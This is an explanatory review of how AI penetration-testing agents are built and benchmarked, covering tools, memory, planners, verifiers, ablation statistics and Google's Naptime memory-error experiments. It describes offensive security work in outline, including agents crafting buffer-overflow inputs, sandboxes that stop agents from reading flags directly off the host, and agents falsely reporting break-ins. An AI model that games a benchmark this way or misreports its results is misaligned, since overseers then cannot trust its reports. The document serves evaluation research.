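# Component tests of AI security agents: what tools, memory, planning and multi-agent roles add

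## How an AI security agent is built and scored

An AI security agent is a language model that runs in a loop to find or exploit a vulnerability. It issues a command to a computer, reads the output, and uses it to choose the next command. Human specialists do similar work called penetration testing, in which they attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. Researchers mostly measure agents on a smaller exercise, the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge. A deliberately vulnerable target holds a secret string, the flag, and recovering it proves that the attack worked.

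The field is young and growing fast. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) collected 81 papers, two from 2023 and 37 from 2025. The early systems only produced text, and a person had to type in the commands and paste back the results. Later systems ran tools themselves, and designers then built teams of cooperating agents. The most recent systems use models trained by trial and error on security tasks. Designers also added parts such as a memory store, a planner, or a second agent that checks the first. It is unclear how much each part helps, and whether it still helps once a stronger model replaces the one it was designed for.

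### The loop

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, write the loop down most explicitly. Each time step t has three parts:

1. Act: r_t, a_t = Act(m_t). The model receives the current memory m_t and produces a response r_t, which contains an action a_t, usually one command.
2. Execute: s_t, o_t = Execute(s_{t−1}, a_t). An ordinary program runs the command in the environment s_{t−1}. The environment changes to s_t and returns an observation o_t, such as printed output or an error message.
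3. Update: m_{t+1} = Update(m_t, r_t, o_t). The program adds the response and the observation to the memory, which becomes the prompt for the next step.

The model interacts with the target only through a program that extracts the command from the model's response, runs it and adds the output to the next prompt. The loop stops when a response contains a final answer instead of a command, or when the run reaches its limit (15 steps in the main Cybench experiments).

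*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) includes a harmless puzzle, 1black0white, that illustrates the loop. The puzzle is a text file of seemingly random numbers that the sender insists is a QR code. Suppose the file has 29 lines with one whole number on each.

At the start, the memory holds only the task description and the file's name. In step 1 the model outputs a command to print the file, and the observation is a column of numbers, most of them nine digits long. The challenge's name suggests that 1 means black and 0 means white. In step 2 the model writes a short script that converts each number to binary, draws the digits as a row of black and white squares, and passes the image to a QR reader. The script fails with an error because the binary numbers lack leading zeros, which leaves the rows with different lengths. In step 3 the model sees the error and pads every row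 to 29 digits, and the QR reader returns a string in flag format. In step 4 the model submits the string, a checker compares it with the stored flag, and the run scores 1.

The main reason to run an agent in a loop is that it can recover from a failed first attempt. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) measured this benefit on ordinary database queries. GPT-4 solved 9.1% of them in a single attempt and 73.7% when it could see the results and try again for up to ten turns. On shell commands the rise was smaller, from 34.0% to 48.5%. Some of the gain comes from the stopping rule, since the run ended as soon as the environment scored an answer as correct, a signal that a real target does not give. In late turns, the models often repeated earlier actions or failed to use what they had just observed. Designers later added several components to try to fix these problems.

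### Tools and the sandbox

The basic tool is the *shell*, the text interface for typing commands to an operating system. It lets the agent run commands itself, whereas early text-only systems needed a person to pass text between the model and the computer. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) give their agents only two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python scripts, and ask the model to state a reason for each call.

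A shell lets an agent enter any command, even an invalid one. For that reason Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, built *typed* interfaces to 38 security tools for their agent, PentestGPT v2. Each interface lists the parameters that a tool accepts, rejects an invalid call before it runs, and sorts the output into fixed fields. They are meant to prevent a common failure, in which the model picks the right approach but gets the tool's syntax wrong.

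Other tools help a model understand software. A *code browser* jumps to the definition of a function or to the places that use it. Without one, a model working on a large codebase has to read whole files, and the few lines that matter are hard to find in the long prompt. A *debugger* pauses a running program and displays the contents of its memory, so the model can observe what the program does instead of guessing. Google's vulnerability-research agent Naptime has both tools. When a program comes without source code, a *decompiler* translates its machine instructions back into something like the original code, which a model can read far better than raw bytes. Shao and colleagues list debuggers among the essential tools for challenges on memory errors, and the decompiler Ghidra among those for reverse engineering, where the solver has to work out what a compiled program does.

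The *sandbox* is an isolated environment in which the agent's commands run. It is usually a Docker container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs, walled off from the rest of the machine. The sandbox is used first to contain damage because, as Yang and colleagues point out, solving a CTF task can require actions that would irreversibly harm a real system. It also protects the score from cheating. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) hide the host machine and Docker's controls from the agent so that it cannot bypass the challenge by reading the flag directly from the target's container.

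Some designers use the word more narrowly, for a place where the model can run its own helper scripts to avoid mistakes in calculation. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) observe in *CyberSecEval 2* that language models are relatively weak at mathematics but can write code to do it for them.

### Memory and retrieval

*Short-term memory* is the running record of the current attempt. The harness (also called a scaffold), which is all the software around the model, keeps this record inside the prompt. Bouchari and colleagues use its common name, scratchpad. Without it, the agent would start every step from nothing and keep printing the same file. The record has to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, so harnesses shorten it. Bouchari and colleagues have the agent summarise the record when it grows too long. Zhang and colleagues keep only the initial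 prompt and the last three responses and observations. Under that rule, if the QR puzzle had needed a fifth step, the agent would no longer have had the numbers it printed in step 1.

*Persistent memory* is stored outside the prompt. PentestGPT v2 has a database of hosts, services, credentials, open sessions and vulnerabilities, and the harness copies only the entries relevant to the current step into each prompt. This should prevent an agent from finding a password early on, filling its context with an hour of other output, and no longer having the password when it reaches the login page. Long prompts also reduce accuracy before the context window is full. In a controlled test by Deng and colleagues, accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the context was 60% full, and to 61% at 80%. The database survives a long session, but Deng and colleagues note that it does not solve the problem of continuity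 between sessions.

With *retrieval*, the harness searches a collection of documents from outside the run for passages that match the current situation and adds them to the prompt. This is meant to help when the model knows little about a tool or vulnerability. Whether the test is fair depends heavily on what the collection contains. Deng and colleagues included tool manuals, public vulnerability descriptions and general attack procedures. They left out published solutions to CTF challenges because an agent that looks up the answer shows only that it can search.

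### Planning, checking and dividing the work

A *planner* decides which line of attack to pursue and when to give it up. It should keep the agent from using its whole budget on the first idea or gathering information endlessly without acting on it. The planner in PentestGPT v2 maintains a tree of possible attacks. During the run, it re-estimates the difficulty of the branches from the expected number of remaining steps, the strength of the evidence so far, the share of the context already in use, and the record of success on that branch. Bouchari and colleagues built a much simpler planner that explores the target first, writes one plan, and hands it to the part of the system that carries it out.

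In a *reflection step*, the model comments on the last observation before it acts again. In the Cybench agent, every response has five fields: reflection, plan and status, thought, log, and action. Writing down what went wrong is meant to keep the model from repeating the same action, as the models of Yang and colleagues often did. Reflection adds no new information, so a misreading can persist.

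A *verifier* checks a result before the system accepts it. Its purpose is to catch false positives, in which the agent confidently reports a break-in that never happened. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) argued that the agent should supply evidence and that conventional code, not a model, should check it. The simplest evidence is a planted flag, because an agent that holds the flag must have got in somewhere. Bouchari and colleagues use a different kind of checker, an *evaluator*, which is itself a language model. It scores the reason for each action before the action runs, and can send it back with criticism up to three times. The evaluator therefore guards more against bad actions than against false claims. Its designers acknowledge a weakness, which is that it judges each action without the full history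 of the run.

CTF benchmarks probably understate the value of a verifier. The benchmark already checks the flag, so a false claim scores nothing whether or not the agent catches it first. In a real penetration test, a person has to read the report, so catching false claims beforehand saves them work.

The last component is a division of labour. In a design with *planner and executor roles*, one instance of a model plans and another issues the commands, each with its own instructions and often its own memory. The roles are split because a single agent that has to explore, plan and execute at once tends to lose track of the task. The drawback is that the executor may never receive information the planner leaves out, and a mistake in the plan spreads to every agent that follows it.

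These labels cover a variety of designs. For example, "planning" is a text field in the Cybench agent, a search algorithm in PentestGPT v2, and a separate agent in Bouchari and colleagues' system, so a result about one is weak evidence about the other two.

### The benchmarks

CyberSecEval 2 (Bhatt et al.), which Meta published in April 2024, covers several security risks. One part tests whether a model can exploit programs of about 100 lines. Most are randomly generated so that a model cannot have memorised the solutions. Some tasks give partial credit. In the basic buffer-overflow tests, a model scores 0.5 for an input that is too long for its reserved space and spills into neighbouring memory, and 1.0 if the input also places the required value there. The average score can therefore rise even if the model fully solves no additional tasks.

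InterCode-CTF, from Yang and colleagues, has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a high-school-level practice site. The agent works in a container and succeeds if it submits the hidden flag. Some tasks turned out to be unsolvable. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), from Palisade Research, leaves those out, as Google DeepMind had done, so percentages reported on this benchmark are not always out of the same number of tasks.

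NYU CTF Bench has 200 challenges from the university-level CSAW competitions of 2017 to 2023, and it also checks for a flag that the model cannot see. Of its six categories, cryptography and reverse engineering together make up 103 challenges and web security only 19, so tools for taking programs apart are more likely to affect scores here than on a set of web applications.

Cybench contains 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Zhang and colleagues grade each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The standard mode again checks whether the agent's answer matches the flag. A second mode splits each task into questions, such as which file contains the flaw, and gives credit for each correct answer.

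The XBOW set consists of 104 vulnerable web applications. Waisman (2024), in *XBOW validation benchmarks*, explains that the security company XBOW commissioned them from outside penetration-testing firms so that no model could have been trained on them. This can no longer be ruled out, because the company released the set to the public in November 2024, with a marker string so that developers could filter it out of their training data. Dhakal and colleagues plant a new random flag before every run, so an agent can't succeed by repeating a memorised flag, though it could still use a memorised solution. They also had to repair about 40 of the applications. Bouchari and colleagues use only 30 of them, so two "XBOW scores" may refer to rather different sets.

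GOAD, short for Game of Active Directory, is a practice network built around Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and permissions in many company networks. OWASP's *Vulnerable Web Applications Directory* lists the full lab as five virtual machines in three domains and two forests. A forest is a group of domains under common administration. The release post, *Game Of Active Directory v2*, describes a parent domain with a child domain, and a separate forest for practising attacks that cross between forests. Deng and colleagues count how many of the five machines an agent takes over. Success usually takes five to ten chained steps across several machines, compared with one to three steps for a typical XBOW task, so GOAD is the natural place to look for benefits from memory and planning. The score is coarse, though, because each machine is worth 20 percentage points.

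### What a score mixes together

Most of these benchmarks score a run only as a success or failure. He et al. object that this score cannot distinguish real capability from adaptation to the benchmark. It also does not show which part of the system produced the success. Dhakal et al. distinguish three possible sources: the model, the general agent loop, and the security-specific components.

The model is the trained network, such as GPT-5. The general loop is what any coding assistant has: a shell, file access, a short-term memory, a default prompt and a stopping rule. A model running in such a loop is a *plain agent*. Dhakal and colleagues use three, the command-line assistants Codex, OpenCode and Pi. None of them is designed with a security-specific planner, multiple roles, persistent memory, retrieval, tree search or browser-based verification. The harness of a specialised system combines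 a general loop with components like these.

The first two layers, the model and the general loop, can each change a score a lot. Bouchari and colleagues ran their simplest agent, a lone executor, with two models. It solved 9 of 30 challenges at least once in three runs with GPT-4.1, and 19 with GPT-5. If they had added a planner when they changed the model, the planner might have been credited with the ten extra challenges. In a comparison of three plain agents, all using GPT-5 and the same budget, Codex solved 70 of the 104 XBOW challenges on its first pass, Pi 58 and OpenCode 57. So "the same model without the harness" can mean different baselines, and a specialised system will look better compared with Pi than with Codex.

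A plain agent whose model codes well can also improvise some of what a designer would otherwise build in. Dhakal and colleagues observe that much of the work on a web challenge is ordinary programming, such as using a variable to keep track of a session or a loop to try one input after another. Commercial assistants, meanwhile, are gaining agent components of their own. Claude Code, the general-purpose baseline of Bouchari and colleagues, has its own memory mechanisms and can start sub-agents with separate contexts when the model chooses. On their 30 challenges, it rarely started sub-agents and relied almost entirely on reading files and running shell commands.

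## What removing a component can and cannot show

Researchers change one part of an agent, keep the rest fixed and compare the scores to separate the effects of the model, the general loop and the security-specific components. They use four designs, and the same component can score differently under each.

### Four designs

*One-at-a-time removal*, which most papers call an ablation, starts from the finished agent. Researchers remove the planner and rerun the benchmark, then put it back and remove the memory, and so on. Each drop in the score measures the effect of one component when all the others are in place. Designers need this number to decide whether the agent can do without its planner, but it is a poor guide to what a planner would add to a much simpler agent.

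A *build-up test* starts with a simple agent and adds components one at a time. Each gain depends on which components the agent already has, so the order in which they are added matters. Papers do not always distinguish build-up tests from ablations. Deng and colleagues describe their test of PentestGPT v2 as an ablation with individual components disabled, but they report the gains from adding components. Typed tool interfaces raise the XBOW score from 54 to 68, and the planner then raises it to 77. The last 9 points are the planner's effect in an agent that already has typed tools.

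A *full factorial* experiment runs every combination of components. It measures each component's average effect and how the components change one another's effects (their interactions). Each extra component doubles the number of combinations, from 4 for two components to 32 for five, so some researchers run only a planned fraction of them. Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, plan to test 16 of the 32 combinations of five add-ons for a coding agent. This lets them estimate the average effects and pairwise interactions, provided that interactions among three or more add-ons are negligible. If they are not, the design cannot fully separate them from the average effects and pairwise interactions.

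A *whole-harness swap* replaces everything around the model. If both harnesses run the same model, the difference in score is the net effect of everything that differs between them, including prompts and stopping rules. It does not show which part mattered, and a difference of zero may mean that a helpful part and a harmful one cancelled out. For this reason, *Beyond the Model* (2026), a study of coding agents, follows its harness comparison with tests in a small modular harness whose parts can be varied separately. If the model changes along with the harness, the harness's net effect cannot be separated from the model's. Baltes and Treude examined 325 published experiments with coding agents, of which 226 compared harnesses, and 35 of those never changed the harness alone.

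Psychotherapy researchers had the same problem earlier. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) discusses a well-known trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. One group received behavioural activation (help with becoming more active), a second also worked on negative thoughts, and a third received the full package, which added work on deeper beliefs. The groups did not differ significantly, and some observers concluded that behavioural activation was sufficient. But the trial tested three of the eight possible combinations of components, and all three included behavioural activation, so it could not measure that component's effect.

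### Why the order matters

Suppose an agent can have a tool, a planner, both or neither, and solves these shares of a benchmark (the numbers are invented):

| | No planner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| **No tool** | 40% | 45% |
| **Tool** | 40% | 60% |

Adding the tool first produces no gain, and adding the planner then produces a gain of 20 points. In the reverse order, the planner adds 5 points and the tool adds 15. The gain from the tool is therefore 0 or 15 points depending on the order, although the final agent is the same.

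Removing the tool from the full agent lowers the score by 15 points, and removing the planner lowers it by 20. These losses sum to 35 points, although the two components together added only 20. The sum is too high because 15 of those 20 points depend on having both components, so they are lost when either one is removed and are counted twice.

Those 15 points are the *interaction*, which is the score with both components, minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither:

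I = 60 − 40 − 45 + 40 = 15

If the effects added up, the full agent would score 40 + 0 + 5 = 45%, and the interaction would be zero. The interaction is positive if the components help each other and negative if they overlap or interfere with each other. Calculating the interaction requires all four cells of the table, but a removal study of two components leaves out the cell with neither.

The *Shapley value* can divide the credit by averaging each component's gain over every possible order of addition. Here the tool gets (0 + 15)/2 = 7.5 points and the planner gets (20 + 5)/2 = 12.5, which add up to the total gain of 20. These averages are less useful for a design decision, because no agent in the table gains 7.5 points from the tool.

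Overlap causes the opposite error, in which a useful component appears to add nothing. If an agent has a memory database and also keeps its own notes in a file, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both would hurt performance. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme case in which every agent in a team has an identical clone. Removing any one agent then has no effect because its clone still covers the work.

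Whether a component helps or hurts can depend on which other components the agent has. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of tool use, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on factual questions and school mathematics, not security tasks. On the factual questions, with a small Llama model, adding structured reasoning to an agent with only tools lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but adding it to an agent with tools, planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254.

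The component appears to hurt or help depending on which other components are present, but the evidence is weak. Each of the four scores comes from a single run of 100 questions. The agent with all four components averaged 0.170 over ten runs, compared with 0.254 in the single run, so much of the reversal may have been chance. A formula with no interactions between components also predicted held-out scores better than one with an interaction for every pair.

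Liu also argues that adding components one at a time is unreliable, but the paper's results contradict its example. Liu says a designer who started with tools on the mathematics problems would stop there, at 22%, and miss the best combination, which scored 43%. However, adding reflection to tools raised the score to 33%, so the designer would have continued, and the best next addition leads to the 43% combination.

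Removing a component can also remove more than its name covers. In Liu's study, the "tool use" component included the command for submitting an answer, so agents without it scored close to zero partly because they had no proper way to submit what they had found.

A component's effect can also depend on the model, so a removal study on one model may not show what the component does for another. In Liu's single-run comparison, adding reflection to an agent with tools lowered the score by 0.072 with the small Llama model and raised it by 0.072 with a larger one.

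### Testing two agents on the same tasks

When two versions of an agent attempt the same tasks, the tasks that both solve or both fail do not help to tell them apart. The *exact McNemar test* therefore uses only the tasks on which they differ. Let b be the number that only the first version solves and c the number that only the second solves. If the component makes no difference, each of these b + c tasks is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

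p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) × (1/2)^(b + c), summed over i from 0 to the smaller of b and c

(If b = c, p is set to 1.) When every changed task goes in the same direction, the formula simplifies to 2 × (1/2)^n, where n is the number of changed tasks. Five changes give p = 0.0625 and six give p = 0.031, so at least six are needed to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. If some tasks change in the other direction, a larger net change is needed. With eight tasks gained and two lost, the net gain is still six, but p is 0.11.

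A net difference of five tasks or fewer therefore cannot pass this test, however large the benchmark. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, removing the planning step lowered the score from 81 to 78 of 85 tasks. That drop could easily be chance, but it could also reflect a small real benefit from planning. Six of Cybench's 40 tasks make up 15 percentage points, so a single pair of runs would not detect a component that adds 10 points.

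The exact test is rather strict: Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that its false-alarm rate barely exceeds 3% even with 100 pairs, below the nominal 5%. They recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the p-value. With this version, five changes in one direction and none in the other are enough for significance at the 5% level (p = 0.031). Its false-alarm rate never exceeded the nominal rate in the 9,595 scenarios they checked.

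Agents also vary from run to run. When Dhakal and colleagues ran the same plain agent twice, 22 of 104 tasks changed outcome. With that many changed tasks, at least 17 must change in the same direction for the exact test to show a significant difference. Repeating the runs and averaging the results for each task reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems and models that solve about half of them. With one run per model and no pairing by task, two models have to differ by 11 percentage points for p < 0.05. Comparing the models task by task lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

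However, repeating runs does not make up for having few tasks. Ten runs on 30 tasks give a better estimate for those 30 tasks, but a different set of 30 might still favour the other agent. Treating the 300 results as 300 separate tasks in a McNemar test would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Baltes and Treude found that only 93 of their 325 experiments reported how much repeated runs varied, so readers often cannot judge the noise.

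### How best-of-k scoring changes a difference

Many security studies report *pass@k*, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k independent attempts. For a single task with solve chance p, the agent fails only if all k attempts fail, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a component raises the solve chance on every task from 0.3 to 0.5:

| Attempts (k) | Without component | With component | Gap in points |
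|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| 2 | 51.0% | 75.0% | 24.0 |
| 5 | 83.2% | 96.9% | 13.7 |
| 10 | 97.2% | 99.9% | 2.7 |

The gap widens slightly at two attempts and then shrinks, because the weaker agent gets enough chances to catch up. On very hard tasks, the gap can keep growing for longer. If a component raises the chance of solving a task from 0.02 to 0.05 per attempt, the gap is 3 points at one attempt and 13 points at five attempts.

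A real benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, and its pass@k is the average of the tasks' separate curves, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) explains. If the tasks' solve chances differ, putting their average into the formula always gives an answer that is too high. For example, if an agent has no chance on half the tasks and a 0.6 chance on the rest, its average is 0.3. The formula then gives a pass@5 of 83%, but the true figure is 49%.

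Two components can improve an agent equally at one attempt but very differently at five. Suppose an agent has a 0.6 chance per attempt of solving each task in the easier half of a benchmark and no chance on the other half. It solves 30% of tasks on average at one attempt, and its pass@5, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts, is about 49.5%. A component that makes success certain on the easier half raises the one-attempt average to 50%, but pass@5 rises only half a point, to 50%. A component that instead raises the chance on the other half to 0.4 gives the same one-attempt average but raises pass@5 to about 96%. High-k scores mostly measure which tasks an agent can solve at all, and only slightly how reliably it solves them. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point, noting that at large k it hardly matters whether a task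 has a solve chance of 0.25 or 0.75.

In the baseline results of *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, GPT-4 solved 40 of 85 tasks in one attempt and 53 in ten. It would have solved nearly all of them in ten if every task had the same 47% chance of being solved on each attempt, as the simple formula assumes. With the extra attempts, its lead over GPT-4o narrowed from 14 tasks to 10.

### Other ways to misread a gap

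An agent near the top of a benchmark has little room to improve. The best agent in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* left four tasks unsolved, so no added component could have produced the six-task gain that the exact test requires. Near the bottom, a component may help an agent get further into an attack without changing the score. Deng and colleagues found that typed tools alone left their agent at two of the five GOAD machines, and they conclude that planning, not tooling, limits success there. But the tools may have brought the agent closer to a third machine, which would not show in the score.

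Unequal budgets are a common problem because a planner makes extra model calls, and an evaluator that sends actions back adds more. If the version with the component also gets more turns or money, the gain may come from those instead of the component. Palisade, for example, added a planning step, raised the limit from 10 turns to 30 and used a stronger model to write the plan, so the improvement at that stage can't be credited to planning alone. Giving both versions the same number of turns isn't always fair either, since one turn may contain several model calls. Comparing them at equal cost is more practical because it shows whether the money would have been better spent on another attempt.

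A new design looks better against a weak baseline. Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) report in *APT-Agent* that their penetration-testing agent succeeded in 84% of runs, compared with 19% for the original PentestGPT. They classify PentestGPT as not fully automated, so the gap combines the effect of their new memory and error-correction modules with the effect of automation, which a plain coding agent would also have provided.

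Contamination tends to hide the effect of a component. A model that has memorized the solution to a public challenge can solve it with or without a debugger, so the task adds nothing to the measured difference. Palisade checked for this by asking an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks. The agent got nine right, seven of them within two turns, which the researchers took as a sign that those seven were easy. They could not determine whether the model had seen the benchmark in training. Baltes and Treude found a contamination check or countermeasure in only 49 of 325 experiments.

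Finally, offering a tool does not mean the model will use it. Suppose a debugger raises the chance of solving a task by 30 percentage points when the model opens it, but the model opens it on only a fifth of the tasks. Removing the debugger then lowers the solve rate by 6 points on average. That figure correctly estimates the effect of offering the tool to this model, but it greatly understates the tool's effect when the model uses it. In the tests by Bouchari and colleagues, Claude Code rarely started sub-agents, so switching them off would probably have changed little. Similarly, the error-correction module in APT-Agent replaces invented names of attack modules with real ones from a database of 3,253, so it has nothing to correct if the model gets the names right.

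Usage logs help, but comparing runs in which the model used a tool with runs in which it didn't can mislead. A model may open the debugger mainly on hard tasks, which would make a useful debugger look harmful. More tool calls aren't evidence of benefit either. In tests by Dhakal and colleagues, Codex made more tool calls over two passes with a security-specific prompt than with the default prompt (6,626 versus 5,077), but it solved fewer challenges (60 and 68, versus 70 in each default pass).

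## Bare prompts against equipped agents: Google's Naptime

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. In June 2024, two of its members tested how much a harness helps a language model find memory errors. In *Project Naptime*, Glazunov and Brand (2024) gave four models the same small programs, first with a bare prompt and then inside an agent called Naptime. This whole-harness swap, in which one side has almost no harness, measures what a full set of components adds. A few extra runs help show how much individual components contribute.

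The bare prompt came from CyberSecEval 2. The model received a program's source code and had to reply with one input string that would make the program fail. It could not run the program or write out any reasoning. Bhatt and colleagues found that no model did well under these conditions, and concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand considered the test unrealistically difficult, since a human researcher makes a guess, tests it and revises it many times. The four models they tested (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro) are long outdated, so the scores don't show what agents can do now.

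### How Naptime works

Naptime follows five principles. The model can write out its reasoning at length, which in the designers' experience made its answers more accurate. It can run the target program and correct attempts that nearly work. It has specialised tools that are kept simple enough for it to handle. An automatic check determines whether each attempt succeeded, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds plausible. The model also makes several independent attempts at each task. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that it would weigh several hypotheses within one attempt, but found this highly inefficient.

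The model has four tools: a code browser, a Python tool, a debugger and a reporter. It uses the Python tool to do arithmetic or to build an input that must be exact to the byte. The debugger runs the target on that input and can pause it at a chosen line. The model uses the reporter to announce success or give up. If it announces success, the controller, an ordinary program, checks whether the target really crashed, so a false claim ends the run without scoring. Each attempt lasts at most 16 steps.

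The harness also compiles the target with *AddressSanitizer*, a tool that surrounds each reserved block of memory with forbidden zones and stops the program as soon as it accesses one. Without it, a program that writes past the end of a block may keep running with no visible error.

### One run in outline

Glazunov and Brand published a full run by GPT-4 on a program of about 100 lines. The program reads a number, then a length, then a string of that length. It copies the string into a 32-byte block without checking that it fits.

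The model first called the code browser five times and correctly identified the unchecked copy. It then wrote a Python script to build an input with a 40-character string, but left out the number that comes first. When the debugger ran the program on this input, the program stopped because it couldn't read the string. The model inferred from the error message that the input's layout was wrong, added the missing number and ran the program again. This time AddressSanitizer detected an overflow, and the model reported success.

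On the same program, GPT-4 answered the bare prompt with a string of letters and no numbers in front. That answer has the same flaw as the agent's first attempt, and the program would have rejected it with the same error. The agent did better because it saw the error and could try again.

Any shell would have displayed that message. The debugger can also pause a program to inspect its memory, but this did not contribute to the correction, because the first run ended before it reached the chosen line and the input was already right by the second. AddressSanitizer may have decided the outcome. The next block of memory began 48 bytes after the start of the first, so the 40 characters did not reach it, and an ordinary build might well have continued without crashing. One run chosen for an appendix can't show how much either tool matters in general, but it is a reason not to assume that the most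 specialised tool contributed the most.

### Buffer overflows

The first set was CyberSecEval 2's buffer-overflow tests, which give half a point for an overflow that does not write the required value to the neighbouring memory.

| Model | Bare prompt, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Bare prompt, 10 | Naptime, 10 | Bare prompt, 20 | Naptime, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
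| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

With one attempt, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.02 with the bare prompt to 0.71 in Naptime, and it reached 1.00 within ten attempts. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose only from 0.01 to 0.04, and even with 20 attempts it did hardly better in Naptime than with the bare prompt.

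The bare-prompt scores are even weaker than they look, because every success that Glazunov and Brand saw in their repeated attempts was a half-point answer. Such an answer requires only an input whose length falls within a particular four-byte range. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.20 therefore means that in 20 attempts it half-solved about 40% of the tasks and fully solved none. The GPT models beat the Gemini models because their guesses varied more. With further guessing, scores would have levelled off at around 0.50.

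Glazunov and Brand report an improvement of "up to 20x" by comparing GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.05 in the original CyberSecEval 2 paper with 1.00 in Naptime. That figure includes the effect of the agent's extra attempts. With 20 attempts on each side, the improvement is fivefold. On a single attempt it is about 35-fold, but a ratio means little when the starting score is close to zero, and the gain of 69 percentage points is easier to interpret.

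GPT-3.5 Turbo's tiny gain is weak evidence that the tools were useless to it. Neither the original prompt nor Naptime's mentioned that the task required exploiting a memory error. Glazunov and Brand saw in the logs that this omission held the smaller models back, so they added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it to make the program output a score of 1.0. Gemini 1.5 Flash then rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over 20 attempts. They expected a similar effect for GPT-3.5 Turbo but reported no test of it.

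The harness raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by 25 points, and adding one sentence to the prompt raised it by another 46. The sentence might have done little without the tools, because a model that knows what to look for still has to get the input exactly right. Measuring how the sentence and the tools interact would require a fourth score, for the bare prompt with the extra sentence, which Glazunov and Brand did not publish.

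### Memory corruption and the crash detector

The second set covers a wider range of memory errors, and the model only has to crash the program. For this set, Glazunov and Brand added an intermediate condition, in which the model still answered the bare prompt but AddressSanitizer checked the result. They later found a shortcut and reran the tests without it. Many of the programs contained a function that deliberately stopped the program when it met an unexpected character, so almost any odd input caused a crash. Each cell in the table gives the original figure first, then the figure from the rerun.

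| Model | Bare prompt, 1 attempt | With detector, 1 | Naptime, 1 | With detector, 20 | Naptime, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.15 / 0.09 | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.19 | 0.38 / 0.32 | 0.56 / 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.32 / 0.26 | 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.42 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.26 / 0.22 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.58 |

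In the original tests, GPT-4 Turbo with one attempt scored 20 points higher in Naptime than with the bare prompt. The detector alone accounts for 16 of those points. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse in Naptime (0.26) than with the detector alone (0.28), and the gap widened in the rerun. Glazunov and Brand don't report the number of tasks or the variation between runs, so a two-point difference may be noise.

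The 16 points gained by adding the detector come from a change in scoring. In the intermediate condition, the model gave its one answer before AddressSanitizer ran and never saw the result, so it was no better at finding errors. More of its answers counted because AddressSanitizer stopped the program on overflows that had previously gone unnoticed. This is arguably a fairer way to score, but a reader who compared only the bare prompt with Naptime would credit the agent with all 20 points.

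Inside an agent, the detector also gives the model a report that it can use in its next step. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* describes a 2026 agent that works this way, using AddressSanitizer by default and returning the outcome of each attempt to the model. Glazunov and Brand never ran Naptime without the detector, so the value of this feedback is unknown. Their three conditions form a build-up test, adding components in only one order.

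The agent's advantage is much larger over 20 attempts. GPT-4 Turbo's lead over the detector alone grows from 4 points to 34 in the original tests, and Gemini 1.5 Pro goes from 2 points behind to 25 ahead. With the bare prompt, scores level off by about 20 attempts, which suggests that the models would almost never solve many of the tasks that way. Naptime seems to let them solve some of these tasks, but not reliably.

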